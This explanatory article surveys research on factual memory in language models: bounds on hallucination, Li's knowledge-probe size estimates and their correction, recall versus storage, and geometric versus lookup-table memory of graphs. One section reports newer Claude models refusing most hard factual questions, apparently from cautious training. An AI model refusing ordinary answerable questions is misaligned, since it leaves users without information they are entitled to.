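error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact occurring only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces answers it rates as likely and how often such answers occur in the source. With s = 20%, E = 364 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term alone is 12 percentage points, so the bound is weak.

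Standard training keeps δ small because a model that was consistently overconfident or underconfident could lower its training error by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so the bound is nearly tight for large N.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so even a network with unlimited capacity would make these errors. Facts that occur once serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. A network could in principle store a fact after one exposure, though in practice it often doesn't.

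A model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", and developers can train it to do so after the text-prediction stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9.

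### Li's seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, nearly all for the easier tiers, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 came from Wikidata, and many of these ask when an institution was founded. 345 more ask for a computer scientist's field and one related paper, system or colleague. Li added the remaining 97, mostly by hand.

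Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and to tier 7 if none does. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Points gained in this tier per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
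| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | | 2.2 |

A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores. In the current version of the study, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

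score ≈ 24 + 15.9 × log10(parameters in billions)

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, so a model with 100 billion parameters should score about 56% and one with a trillion about 72%.

Part of this regularity comes from the design. The five landmarks of known size span 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters in four steps, so a tenfold larger model should master about 1.2 more tiers and score 17 points higher. The finding that models from 19 developers fall near the same line is more informative, because the design doesn't guarantee it.

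At roughly ten bits each, the 1,400 answers total 14,000 bits, and even the smallest model in the study could store more than 10,000 times that much. The questions are a sample that shows how far a model's knowledge extends from common facts to rare ones. The method therefore assumes that developers train on broadly similar text and that none of them has trained on the questions.

To check the line, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. But Li's estimate was 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. For a model of unknown size, the 90% band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

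### Experts and release dates

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number active on any one token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that networks can store facts in weights they seldom use. But the evidence is weaker than the R² values suggest, because the models have similar numbers of active parameters, which makes it hard for that number to predict scores. In an earlier version of the data, the typical error was 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

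Li also tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues reported that the model size needed for a given benchmark performance halves every three to four months, a trend they called the Densing Law. If this applied to facts, models of a fixed size should gain 1.29 points a month on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it could be zero.

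Scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, by contrast rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed model size. Size accounted for only 52% of the variation in these scores, against 90% for Li's test on the same 30 models. Li concludes that developers have learned to fit more reasoning ability into each parameter but not more facts, as one would expect if isolated facts can't be compressed.

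### Why the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion

The first version of the study attracted attention for its estimates of the size of closed models, especially its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran the analysis using Li's published code and found two problems. Correcting both lowers the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

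The larger problem was the scoring. In the first version, a wrong answer scored −1 and a refusal scored 0. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so their scores on the hard tiers were often negative. Li had written that these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. Removing this floor lowered the average score of models with under a billion parameters from about 0.05 to about −0.39, and that of models with over 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51.

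Removing the floor made the line much steeper, so ten extra points of score multiplied the estimated size by 2.3 instead of 4.8. The change matters most for models that score above every open model, because their estimates come from extending the line. The fit also became worse, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% band widened from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, nearly all of them hard. In 86 cases, two or more researchers with the same name had substantial citation counts. In 45, at least three Wikidata entries had the same label. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

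Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. He also recalculated the estimates with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with either all open models or only mixtures of experts. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". He had chosen the original settings because they gave a high R² on open models. A high R² was not a reliable guide, since Sturgeon and Chan found a smaller penalty that fitted the open models even better and gave much lower estimates for the closed ones.

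The revised study applies no penalty, so the floor is irrelevant, and it leaves out 89 questions that failed Li's own check for ambiguity. It gives a 90% band with each estimate.

| Model | First version | Sturgeon and Chan | Li's revision, with 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) |
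| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion (0.2 to 2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion (0.2 to 2.5) |

Even the wide band for GPT-5.5 probably understates the uncertainty, because very few of the open models used for the fit have a trillion parameters or more. Sturgeon and Chan don't consider their own estimate of 1.5 trillion reliable either, and they take the size of the change as evidence that the method can't yet measure closed models.

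The findings about open models held up better. Scores still rose steadily with size under every scoring rule, though R² varied between 0.78 and 0.92. Release date still made almost no difference when Sturgeon and Chan allowed for differences between developers and model families, or removed the landmark models. They objected only to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover recall of facts.

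### Models that refuse to answer

A model may refuse a question even though it has memorised the answer. Li's revised scoring treats a refusal the same as a wrong answer, and so does Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a public release of the benchmark with responses from 170 models.

Refusals can greatly reduce a model's estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. In tier 5, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. On Li's line, the 21.5-point gap would make Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet. The same line puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion. Li attributes most of these drops to more cautious training. He can't confirm that the newer models still know the answers, so he treats their estimates as lower bounds.

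No scoring rule treats cautious and bold models equally. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model gains by always guessing. In the three hardest tiers, 98% of GPT-4.1's failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. With the original one-point penalty, a model does best if it answers only when it is more than 50% confident, as in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme with t = 0.5.

A model's size can also be estimated without asking it questions. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gives models fragments of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks how often they predict the next word correctly. Every developer's training data probably contains these texts many times, so differences in the data should matter less than they do for obscure facts. Nikolić combined the results for many texts and fragment lengths into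 one number per model. Among 19 open models that use all their parameters on every token, this number predicted size with an R² of 0.95. For 16 mixtures of experts, the method's estimates of minimum size never exceeded the true size. The method measures memory for exact wording, though, which can differ from memory for facts.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

A model can also fail to recall a fact that it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text before it in the original passage, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known if the model could also correctly answer four questions about it, two in each direction.

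GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not answer questions about 26 to 34% of them when they had to respond immediately. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, against 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues' forecast of 10¹⁸ parameters now looks far too pessimistic, although Wikipedia facts are easier than those in Li's hardest tiers.

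Small models still fail mainly because they haven't stored the facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion version had failed to store 23%. As models grow, a larger share of their errors comes from failing to recall facts they have stored. These errors bias Li's estimates when a closed model is better or worse at recall than open models of the same size. Otherwise they don't necessarily do so, because the open models used for the fit make them too.

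Calderon and colleagues also offer a new explanation of the reversal curse. The models did worse on questions asked in the reverse direction, but not when the questions were multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. However, a store that works in only one direction could produce the same result. If a question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, the model can look up where Oasis first played and check whether it matches.

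### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This seems to help them recall facts even when a question has no steps to reason through, such as when someone joined a hall of fame. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning-trained models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models did 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when forced to skip their reasoning.

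Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two causes. One is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with the model's own reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit came partly from the number of tokens. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and the last position can use the results. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the answers worse.

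The other cause is that the model recalls related facts as it reasons. When Gekhman and colleagues let the model try each question up to 100 times, filler text recovered only part of the benefit of real reasoning. They then extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. The model did much better with this list than with meaningless text of the same length. For example, it could name the tenth king of Nepal after seeing a list of the first nine. If the model works as an associative memory, the related facts may bring the lookup key closer to the stored one, but the experiment did not examine the weights.

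Self-reminding can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

Reasoning therefore also affects estimates of size. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found that it raised scores by 2.3 points on average. The gain was concentrated in tiers 3 and 4 and absent in tier 7, where most models probably have no stored answer to recover. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which on Li's line makes its estimated size twelve times larger with reasoning than without, although the weights are the same.

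## The claim that memorised facts form a geometry

To find out how a network stores its facts, researchers have to examine its embeddings or set a task that one kind of store would make easy and another would make hard. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did both. Their paper, first posted in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that networks trained on arbitrary pairs usually arranged their embeddings into a kind of map, even when a lookup table would have fitted in the weights and been quicker to learn.

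In a summary for general readers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the two kinds of store to two ways of recording which countries border each other. One is a table that lists pairs of neighbouring countries, and the other is an atlas that places each country near its neighbours. Both show whether two countries share a border. But the atlas also shows how far apart two distant countries are and can be used to plan a route between them, although the table doesn't include distances or routes.

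### Two ways to store the same pairs

The facts in these experiments are the links in a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of them linked to each other. Each node has its own token. In training, the network is given one node and has to output one of its neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat the links as atomic facts because the other links give no statistical clue to whether two particular nodes are linked.

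In an associative memory, the score of node y when the network sees node x is

score(x, y) = e(x)ᵀ W e(y), where W is the sum of e(a) e(b)ᵀ over all linked pairs (a, b)

Here e(x) is the embedding of x. W is the sum of outer products from the theory of associative memory, except that the same random embeddings serve as both keys and values. The score is high if x and y are neighbours and near zero otherwise, whether they are two steps apart or two hundred.

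In the simplest geometric memory, the score is

score(x, y) = e(x) · e(y)

Without W, the embeddings themselves must record the links, so training has to turn the vectors of neighbours towards each other. Each node has only one vector, so turning it towards one neighbour also changes its position relative to all the other nodes. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the dot product of two nodes' vectors then comes to reflect how many steps apart the nodes are, even if they never appeared together in training.

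Both formulas can be written in terms of the adjacency matrix, a square grid with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. The W of an associative memory is this matrix in rotated coordinates. An associative memory stores the links exactly, and its size grows with the number of links. A geometric memory approximately factorises the matrix into the table of embeddings times its transpose, so its size grows with the number of nodes times the length of each embedding.

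### A ring of six nodes

Six nodes, A to F, are arranged in a ring so that each is linked to the two beside it. An eigenvector of this graph gives each node a number such that replacing every node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers multiplies the whole list by a constant, the eigenvalue. For example, the numbers 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, assigned to A to F in order, form an eigenvector. A's neighbours, B and F, add up to 1, which is A's own number, and B's neighbours, A and C, add up to 0.5, which is B's. The same is true of the other nodes, so the eigenvalue is 1. The ring has six independent eigenvectors.

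| Eigenvalue | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The top row is the same for every node, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two rows below it can serve as coordinates, with A at (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.87), C at (−0.5, 0.87) and so on. The six nodes are then evenly spaced around a circle in the order of the ring, and the dot product of two nodes depends only on how many steps apart they are.

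| Steps apart | Pair seen in training | Score in a lookup table | Dot product on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the node itself) | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | no | 0 | −1 |

The training data contain only pairs one step apart, but the circle also ranks pairs two and three steps apart. Its one fault as a memory for links is that each node's best match is itself.

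When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a small transformer on the links of a ring of 15 nodes, the similarity between two nodes' embeddings fell gradually with their distance around the ring, much as in this calculation. They found comparable maps for a four-by-four grid, a small graph of four paths meeting at a centre, and an irregular graph in two separate pieces. The maps also formed in two models without attention: a simple network and Mamba, which reads text using a running memory.

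### Finding the first step of an unseen path

A map is only interesting as a form of memory if the network can use it. To test whether it can, Noroozizadeh and colleagues adapted a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024 so that networks trained to predict the next token would fail. The task uses a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a root. The network is given the outer end of a path and must write out the whole path from the root.

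Suppose one path runs from the root through A, B, C and D to E, and the network is given E and must write out the path. Choosing A is hard, because with 10,000 paths the root has 10,000 neighbours, and A has no direct link to E. After that, each node has only one onward link, so the rest is easy.

In the 2024 version, the prompt listed the links of a new, small graph each time. Transformers failed even on tiny graphs. They quickly learned the later steps by copying from the list, so those steps gave no further training signal, and the models were left guessing the first step.

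The new version uses a single giant graph, and the network has to store its links in the weights. Some training examples state one link each, in both directions, and together they cover the whole graph. Other examples give the end of a path and ask for the path. These cover about three-quarters of the paths, and the network is tested on the rest. It has seen every link on the test paths separately, but none of those paths as a whole.

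The researchers then made the task harder by using only the first step of each path example for training, so the network received no feedback about the nodes in between. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers and Mamba networks still predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. Random guessing among the root's neighbours would succeed once in 5,000 or 10,000 tries. Accuracy was lower in some settings but far above chance in all of them.

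This is difficult to explain if the network stores the links in a table. Before writing its first token, it would have to look up the node before E, then the node before that, and so on back to the root's neighbour, which takes ten lookups on the longest paths. Learning such a chain by gradient descent is hard because getting most of the lookups right still produces a wrong answer, so partial progress doesn't reduce the error. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with their length.

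If the embeddings of all the nodes on a path point in roughly the same direction, the network can solve the task in a single comparison by choosing the neighbour of the root that is most similar to E. Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured the similarity between the end of each path and the first node of every path, and pairs from the same path were clearly the most alike.

Earlier experiments also found networks combining memorised links, but under easier conditions. They used chains of only two links, or graphs of about 200 nodes with paths of different lengths, so that a network could learn short paths before long ones. The new result did not depend on this kind of help. It also extends, with lower accuracy, to a graph in which every node along the path branches in two, so the network must choose at each step. Accuracy on that graph was much lower when the test paths shared no branches with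 the training paths.

On the large graphs, networks trained only on links in the outward direction failed, probably because of the reversal curse. During training, the researchers inserted a few meaningless "pause" tokens before the answer, which gave the network more computation and sped up learning.

### What happens when the embeddings can't move

If the geometry of the embeddings makes the task possible, a network with fixed embeddings should fail. Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the embeddings frozen at their random starting values and everything else trainable. The network had not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the training data, even with a search over training settings. With trainable embeddings, accuracy rose after about 2,000 passes.

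This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the networks were chaining lookups in a table. A frozen network could have learned the chain, or built a geometry in one of its later layers, and it did neither. But the control doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry, because these networks use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, and freezing them also restricts the output. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the result preliminary and acknowledge that nobody has proved this particular task hard to learn with a lookup table. Most existing proofs show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, without showing which one.

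### Four explanations that fail

A lookup table and a geometry both fit the training data, so something in training must favour the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four likely reasons and found evidence against each.

Networks grouped nodes by path even when they were trained only on single links, and the groups were especially clear in Mamba. The geometry therefore doesn't require path examples, which might have produced it because grouping nodes by path helps a network find paths. When training did include path examples, the nodes on the test paths were grouped too, although none of those examples had included them.

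They also took networks trained in this way and fine-tuned them on the first step of some paths. Accuracy on unseen paths was briefly high, then collapsed, as often happens when a network is fine-tuned on something new. The brief success at least shows that training on single links had already produced a usable map.

The 12-layer transformer had room for a lookup table, so limited capacity did not force it to find something more compact. A graph of 50,000 nodes has about 50,000 links, or 100,000 facts when both directions count. Specifying one node out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the facts total at most 1.6 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, storing them takes fewer than a million parameters, and the transformer has about 21 million attention and MLP weights.

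The researchers also tested the point directly on the small graphs. They froze the embeddings and left one weight matrix trainable, so the network could store the links only as a table. It memorised them all. When they unfroze the embeddings, the same setup produced a geometry. A geometry also formed with 512 numbers per embedding, far more than a 15-node ring needs, and without weight decay or dropout, which are commonly used to discourage memorisation.

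**Ease of optimisation.** Gradient descent finds a lookup table much faster than it finds the geometry, so speed doesn't explain why training would favour the geometry. With frozen 512-dimensional embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, the table contained every link of each small graph after two steps, close to the single step that theory allows. With trainable embeddings, the geometry of the small path-star graph took about 100 steps to form. In other runs it took about 200, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it didn't form at all.

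These speeds come from separate runs with different settings, and only wide networks learn the table that fast. Networks with embeddings of 16 or 32 numbers took 500 to 1,000 steps to memorise the links at lower learning rates. The runs therefore show that a table can be easy to find, but not that a single network builds a table and later replaces it. For that claim, Noroozizadeh and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies of grokking, in which transformers fitted a set of facts long before they could combine them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues regard memorising a graph as perhaps the simplest case of grokking.

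A map and a table need similar amounts of space to store a path-star graph or a ring, because these graphs have about as many links as nodes. Arbitrary links also follow no short rule that could replace the table. Many theorists hold that gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, but this tendency may not explain why a network would store these graphs as a map.

For the path-star graph with 10,000 paths of six nodes, including the root, a table needs about 16 bits per link, or 31 if it stores each link both ways. A geometry must give each path its own direction, which takes at least about 13 coordinates. Each coordinate must distinguish six positions along the path, which takes 2.6 bits, for a total of about 34 bits per node. By this rough count, which leaves out constants, the geometry needs at least as many bits as the table.

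Another common measure of simplicity is the size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. By this measure, a table that stores links in one direction needs at most √(number of links) and a geometry needs at least √(number of nodes), so they are again almost equal. Storing both directions at most doubles the table's size on either measure. This small advantage for the geometry can't be the whole explanation, because a small transformer trained on links in only one direction still formed a geometry.

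The proof covers only sparse graphs, in which the number of links grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In a graph where every node has hundreds of neighbours, a table would need many more entries than there are nodes, so compact storage might matter again.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the unanswered question the memorisation puzzle. They doubt that it can be answered by the explanation Huang and colleagues gave for two-hop reasoning, which relies on gradient descent's known tendency to fill in the missing entries of a matrix in the simplest way consistent with the given ones. When a network trains only on links, the data specify every entry of the adjacency matrix, so there is nothing to fill in. The explanation might still lie in subtler measures of simplicity, such as how sharply the error rises when the weights change slightly.

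### How a two-layer network arrives at a circle

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also studied the simpler question of how a geometry can arise from single links at all. They used a network that consists only of embeddings, with the dot product of two embeddings as the score. This network is a version of Node2Vec, an established method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors, and it has no matrix in which to store an ordinary lookup table.

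Let V be the table of embeddings, with one row for each node. A training step changes it by

ΔV = η C V, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ

T contains the true probability that each node follows each other node, which in a ring is one half for each neighbour. P contains the network's current predictions, and η is the learning rate. Each step pulls a node towards nodes it predicts too rarely and away from nodes it predicts too often.

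If the embeddings of the six-node ring start out random and long, each one has a much larger dot product with itself than with any other, so the network predicts that every node follows itself. C then has the same eigenvectors as the ring, with eigenvalues 0, −1, −1, −3, −3 and −4, in the order of the table of eigenvectors above. The parts of the embeddings with negative eigenvalues shrink. If C stayed the same for ten steps with η = 0.1, the embeddings would keep 35% of the part that forms the circle, 3% of the next pair and less than 1% of the last, in which the numbers alternate between 1 and −1.

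But C changes as the embeddings shrink. They overlap more, the predictions spread to other nodes, and the eigenvalues of C rise. The circle's eigenvalues reach zero first, so the circle stops shrinking while the other parts continue to fade. In this ring, the circle settles at a squared radius of about 1.16. The part that is equal for all nodes never changes, and it doesn't affect the predictions because it adds the same amount to every score. The embeddings end up on a circle that training no longer changes.

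Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in networks with 100 numbers per embedding. On the 15-node ring and the grid, the embeddings ended up using only two dimensions. This tendency towards the leading eigenvectors is known as spectral bias. Earlier theories derived it by assuming short embeddings, a penalty on large weights, early stopping or training on longer walks through the graph, but none of these were present here. The network could even have stored an unusual kind of table, in which each link has its own coordinate, set to 1 for the two nodes it joins. The 15-node ring would have needed only 15 of the 100 coordinates for this.

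The leading eigenvectors also explain why the map contains information about distant nodes. Suppose we count each node in the six-node ring as its own neighbour, which raises every eigenvalue by one, to 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1. Replacing the number at each node with the sum over its neighbours, four times in a row, multiplies each eigenvector by the fourth power of its eigenvalue, which gives 81, 16, 16, 0, 0 and 1. Almost all of what remains is in the constant part and the circle. A network that keeps only the circle therefore keeps the information that matters over long distances and loses detail about immediate neighbours.

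The researchers describe their account as an informed intuition with a partial proof. It relies on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which they observed but can't explain. The account also doesn't solve the memorisation puzzle, because the two-layer network has no ordinary lookup table as an alternative to the geometry. They conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias, weakened by some table storage. The maps in transformers resemble those in the two-layer network but are less tidy.

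### Why some maps zigzag

In some networks, neighbouring nodes end up far apart and nodes two steps apart end up close together, so a path through the map zigzags. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this pattern, which can look like a failure to form a geometry, as a correction for the fault noted above, that a node on the circle is most similar to itself.

Once the two-layer network settles on the six-node circle, it gives a node a 39% probability of following itself and only 22% to each of its neighbours. The alternating eigenvector can fix this, but only with a negative weight. The product of two nodes' entries in that eigenvector is 1 if they are an even number of steps apart and −1 if they are an odd number apart. Subtracting half of this product from the scores on the circle lowers a node's score for itself by 0.5 and raises its score for each neighbour by 0.5.

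| Steps apart | Circle alone | Circle with the alternating correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the node itself) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 |

The real neighbours now have the highest score. But the embeddings contain a coordinate that flips sign with every step, and nodes three steps apart score higher than nodes two steps apart, so the scores no longer fall steadily with distance.

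A network that scores nodes by the dot product of their embeddings can't make this correction, because the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. It needs either a separate set of output vectors or a middle layer that can reverse a sign, and the zigzags appeared in networks that had one of these. When the researchers linked each node to itself, which makes the high self-score correct, most of the zigzagging disappeared.

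Word embeddings show the same contrast. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reviews results on methods such as word2vec, which learn a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. When each word has a single vector that serves as both input and output, training recovers only the directions with positive eigenvalues. With separate input and output vectors, training also recovers the directions with negative eigenvalues, but as if those eigenvalues were positive.

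Noroozizadeh and colleagues still count zigzagging networks as geometric, under a broader definition that lets each direction of the embeddings have its own positive or negative weight. They tested this on the 15-node ring by deleting every connection in the middle layer that mixed one direction with another. The network still ranked each node's true neighbours first, by a margin of 7.87, so the embeddings must have contained the links. The alternating pattern is a known way to approximately divide a graph into two groups with most links running between them. It is unknown whether the pattern is useful for reasoning.

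The broader definition also includes factorisations that keep all the eigenvectors at full strength, and these reproduce the adjacency matrix exactly. Their scores contain no more information about distant nodes than a table's do, although a researcher could still extract the distances from the embeddings. A network can therefore be geometric in this sense without the geometry helping it find paths.

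A plot of embeddings can also look like a map when the embeddings themselves don't form one. Suppose the nodes of a path have the embeddings (1, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 1, …) and so on. Each node resembles its neighbours but is unrelated to all the others. Software that draws these embeddings in three dimensions can make them look like a smooth curve, because it adds some global order. The researchers therefore also compared similarities between all pairs of nodes, and measured how much of the embeddings lay along each eigenvector.

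### When the table wins

In these experiments, the starting size of the embeddings strongly affected whether the network formed a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues normally drew the starting numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in GPT models, and on the 15-node ring this gave a geometry under every setting they reported. With a standard deviation of 1, the default in a popular programming library, and a low learning rate, the network memorised the ring as a pure lookup table. Its embeddings stayed almost at right angles to one another, and the test that had given 7.87 now gave −0.75.

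Raising the learning rate a thousandfold made this network more geometric, and so did adding strong weight decay. Dropout with a slightly higher learning rate had a similar but weaker effect. None of these changes was necessary with the smaller starting embeddings. Perhaps large random embeddings already work well as keys, so a network that learns slowly can fit the links before the embeddings have moved far. The researchers tested these settings only on the ring and did not work out which of them decides the outcome in general. Reddy and colleagues later reported networks that memorised rings and chains perfectly without forming a geometric map.

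Noroozizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence on path-finding comes from symbolic tasks and a narrow family of graphs, with small and medium-sized networks trained from scratch. In ordinary language, a name may span several tokens, and texts state relations in many ways, so it isn't clear that a similar map would form. Results on two-hop questions in natural language, such as the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo, have so far been mixed. The researchers also don't know how to tell how much of a deep network's memory is a table and how much is a geometry, because the two can coexist in the same weights.

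The most important limit for isolated facts is that the paper accepts a lookup table as an adequate account of disjoint facts, and argues that a geometric view becomes necessary only when facts depend on one another. If each person in a list has a unique identity code, the graph consists of separate pairs, with no routes longer than one step for a geometry to represent. In a ring, each node belongs to two facts, so the facts form a chain even though none of them can be inferred from the rest. The invented biographies lie between these cases. No person is linked directly to another, but two people with the same employer or birth city are two steps apart.

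## Facts stored in the embedding of their subject

The invented biographies attach several facts to each person, a case the work on graphs did not cover. In May 2026 Ravfogel and colleagues studied a simpler version of such facts. They gave each of N subjects one answer for each of R relations. For each relation, they assigned the answers by randomly shuffling the same list of N entities, so no two subjects share an answer. They argue that a network with learned embeddings stores each subject's answers in that subject's embedding, as a sum of vectors, and uses the MLP layer only to select one of them.

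The shared list makes the task harder than the one Nichani and colleagues analysed. In their task, each relation had its own set of answers, so the relation alone ruled out most of the wrong ones.

### How a small MLP selects the answer

Suppose everyone in an office buys a present for one colleague and covers another colleague's holidays. Ada buys for Bea and covers for Cleo. Each person has a code of 1s and −1s, say (1, −1, 1) for Bea and (−1, −1, 1) for Cleo. Ada's embedding contains both codes, one after the other, with a zero at the end:

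Ada = (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 0)

A relation's embedding is all zeros except for the last place, which holds the relation's number, 1 for presents and 2 for holidays. When the question is whose holidays Ada covers, the attention part adds the two embeddings:

(1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 2)

The MLP computes a penalty p for each block of three numbers, equal to twice the difference between the block's position and the number at the end. This gives 2 for the first block and 0 for the second. It then replaces every number x in a block with

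max(x − p, 0) − max(−x − p, 0)

which moves x towards zero by p and stops at zero. The first block disappears, because its numbers are all 1 or −1. The second passes through unchanged, and the output is (−1, −1, 1), the code for Cleo. The same weights would work for any other office, because nothing in them refers to Ada, Bea or Cleo.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that codes of 6 log2(N) numbers are long enough to distinguish N entities, so with R relations each embedding needs 6R log2(N) + 1 numbers. The MLP needs a number of neurons proportional to R log N. For 4,096 entities and 16 relations, each code has 72 numbers and each embedding has 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds six numbers per relation to each embedding. Attention can also select the code for the relation without an MLP, using one head for each relation.

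A trained network can spread each answer's vector over all the coordinates of the embedding, in a different way for each relation, and add the results together instead of keeping the codes in separate blocks. The vectors then overlap, but a network can still separate them if the embedding is long enough.

### Embeddings of 128 numbers instead of 512

To see whether training finds this arrangement, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. With embeddings of 128 numbers or more, the networks learned every fact regardless of the number of relations. When the subjects' embeddings were frozen at random values, the networks needed embeddings of 512 numbers to learn 16 relations.

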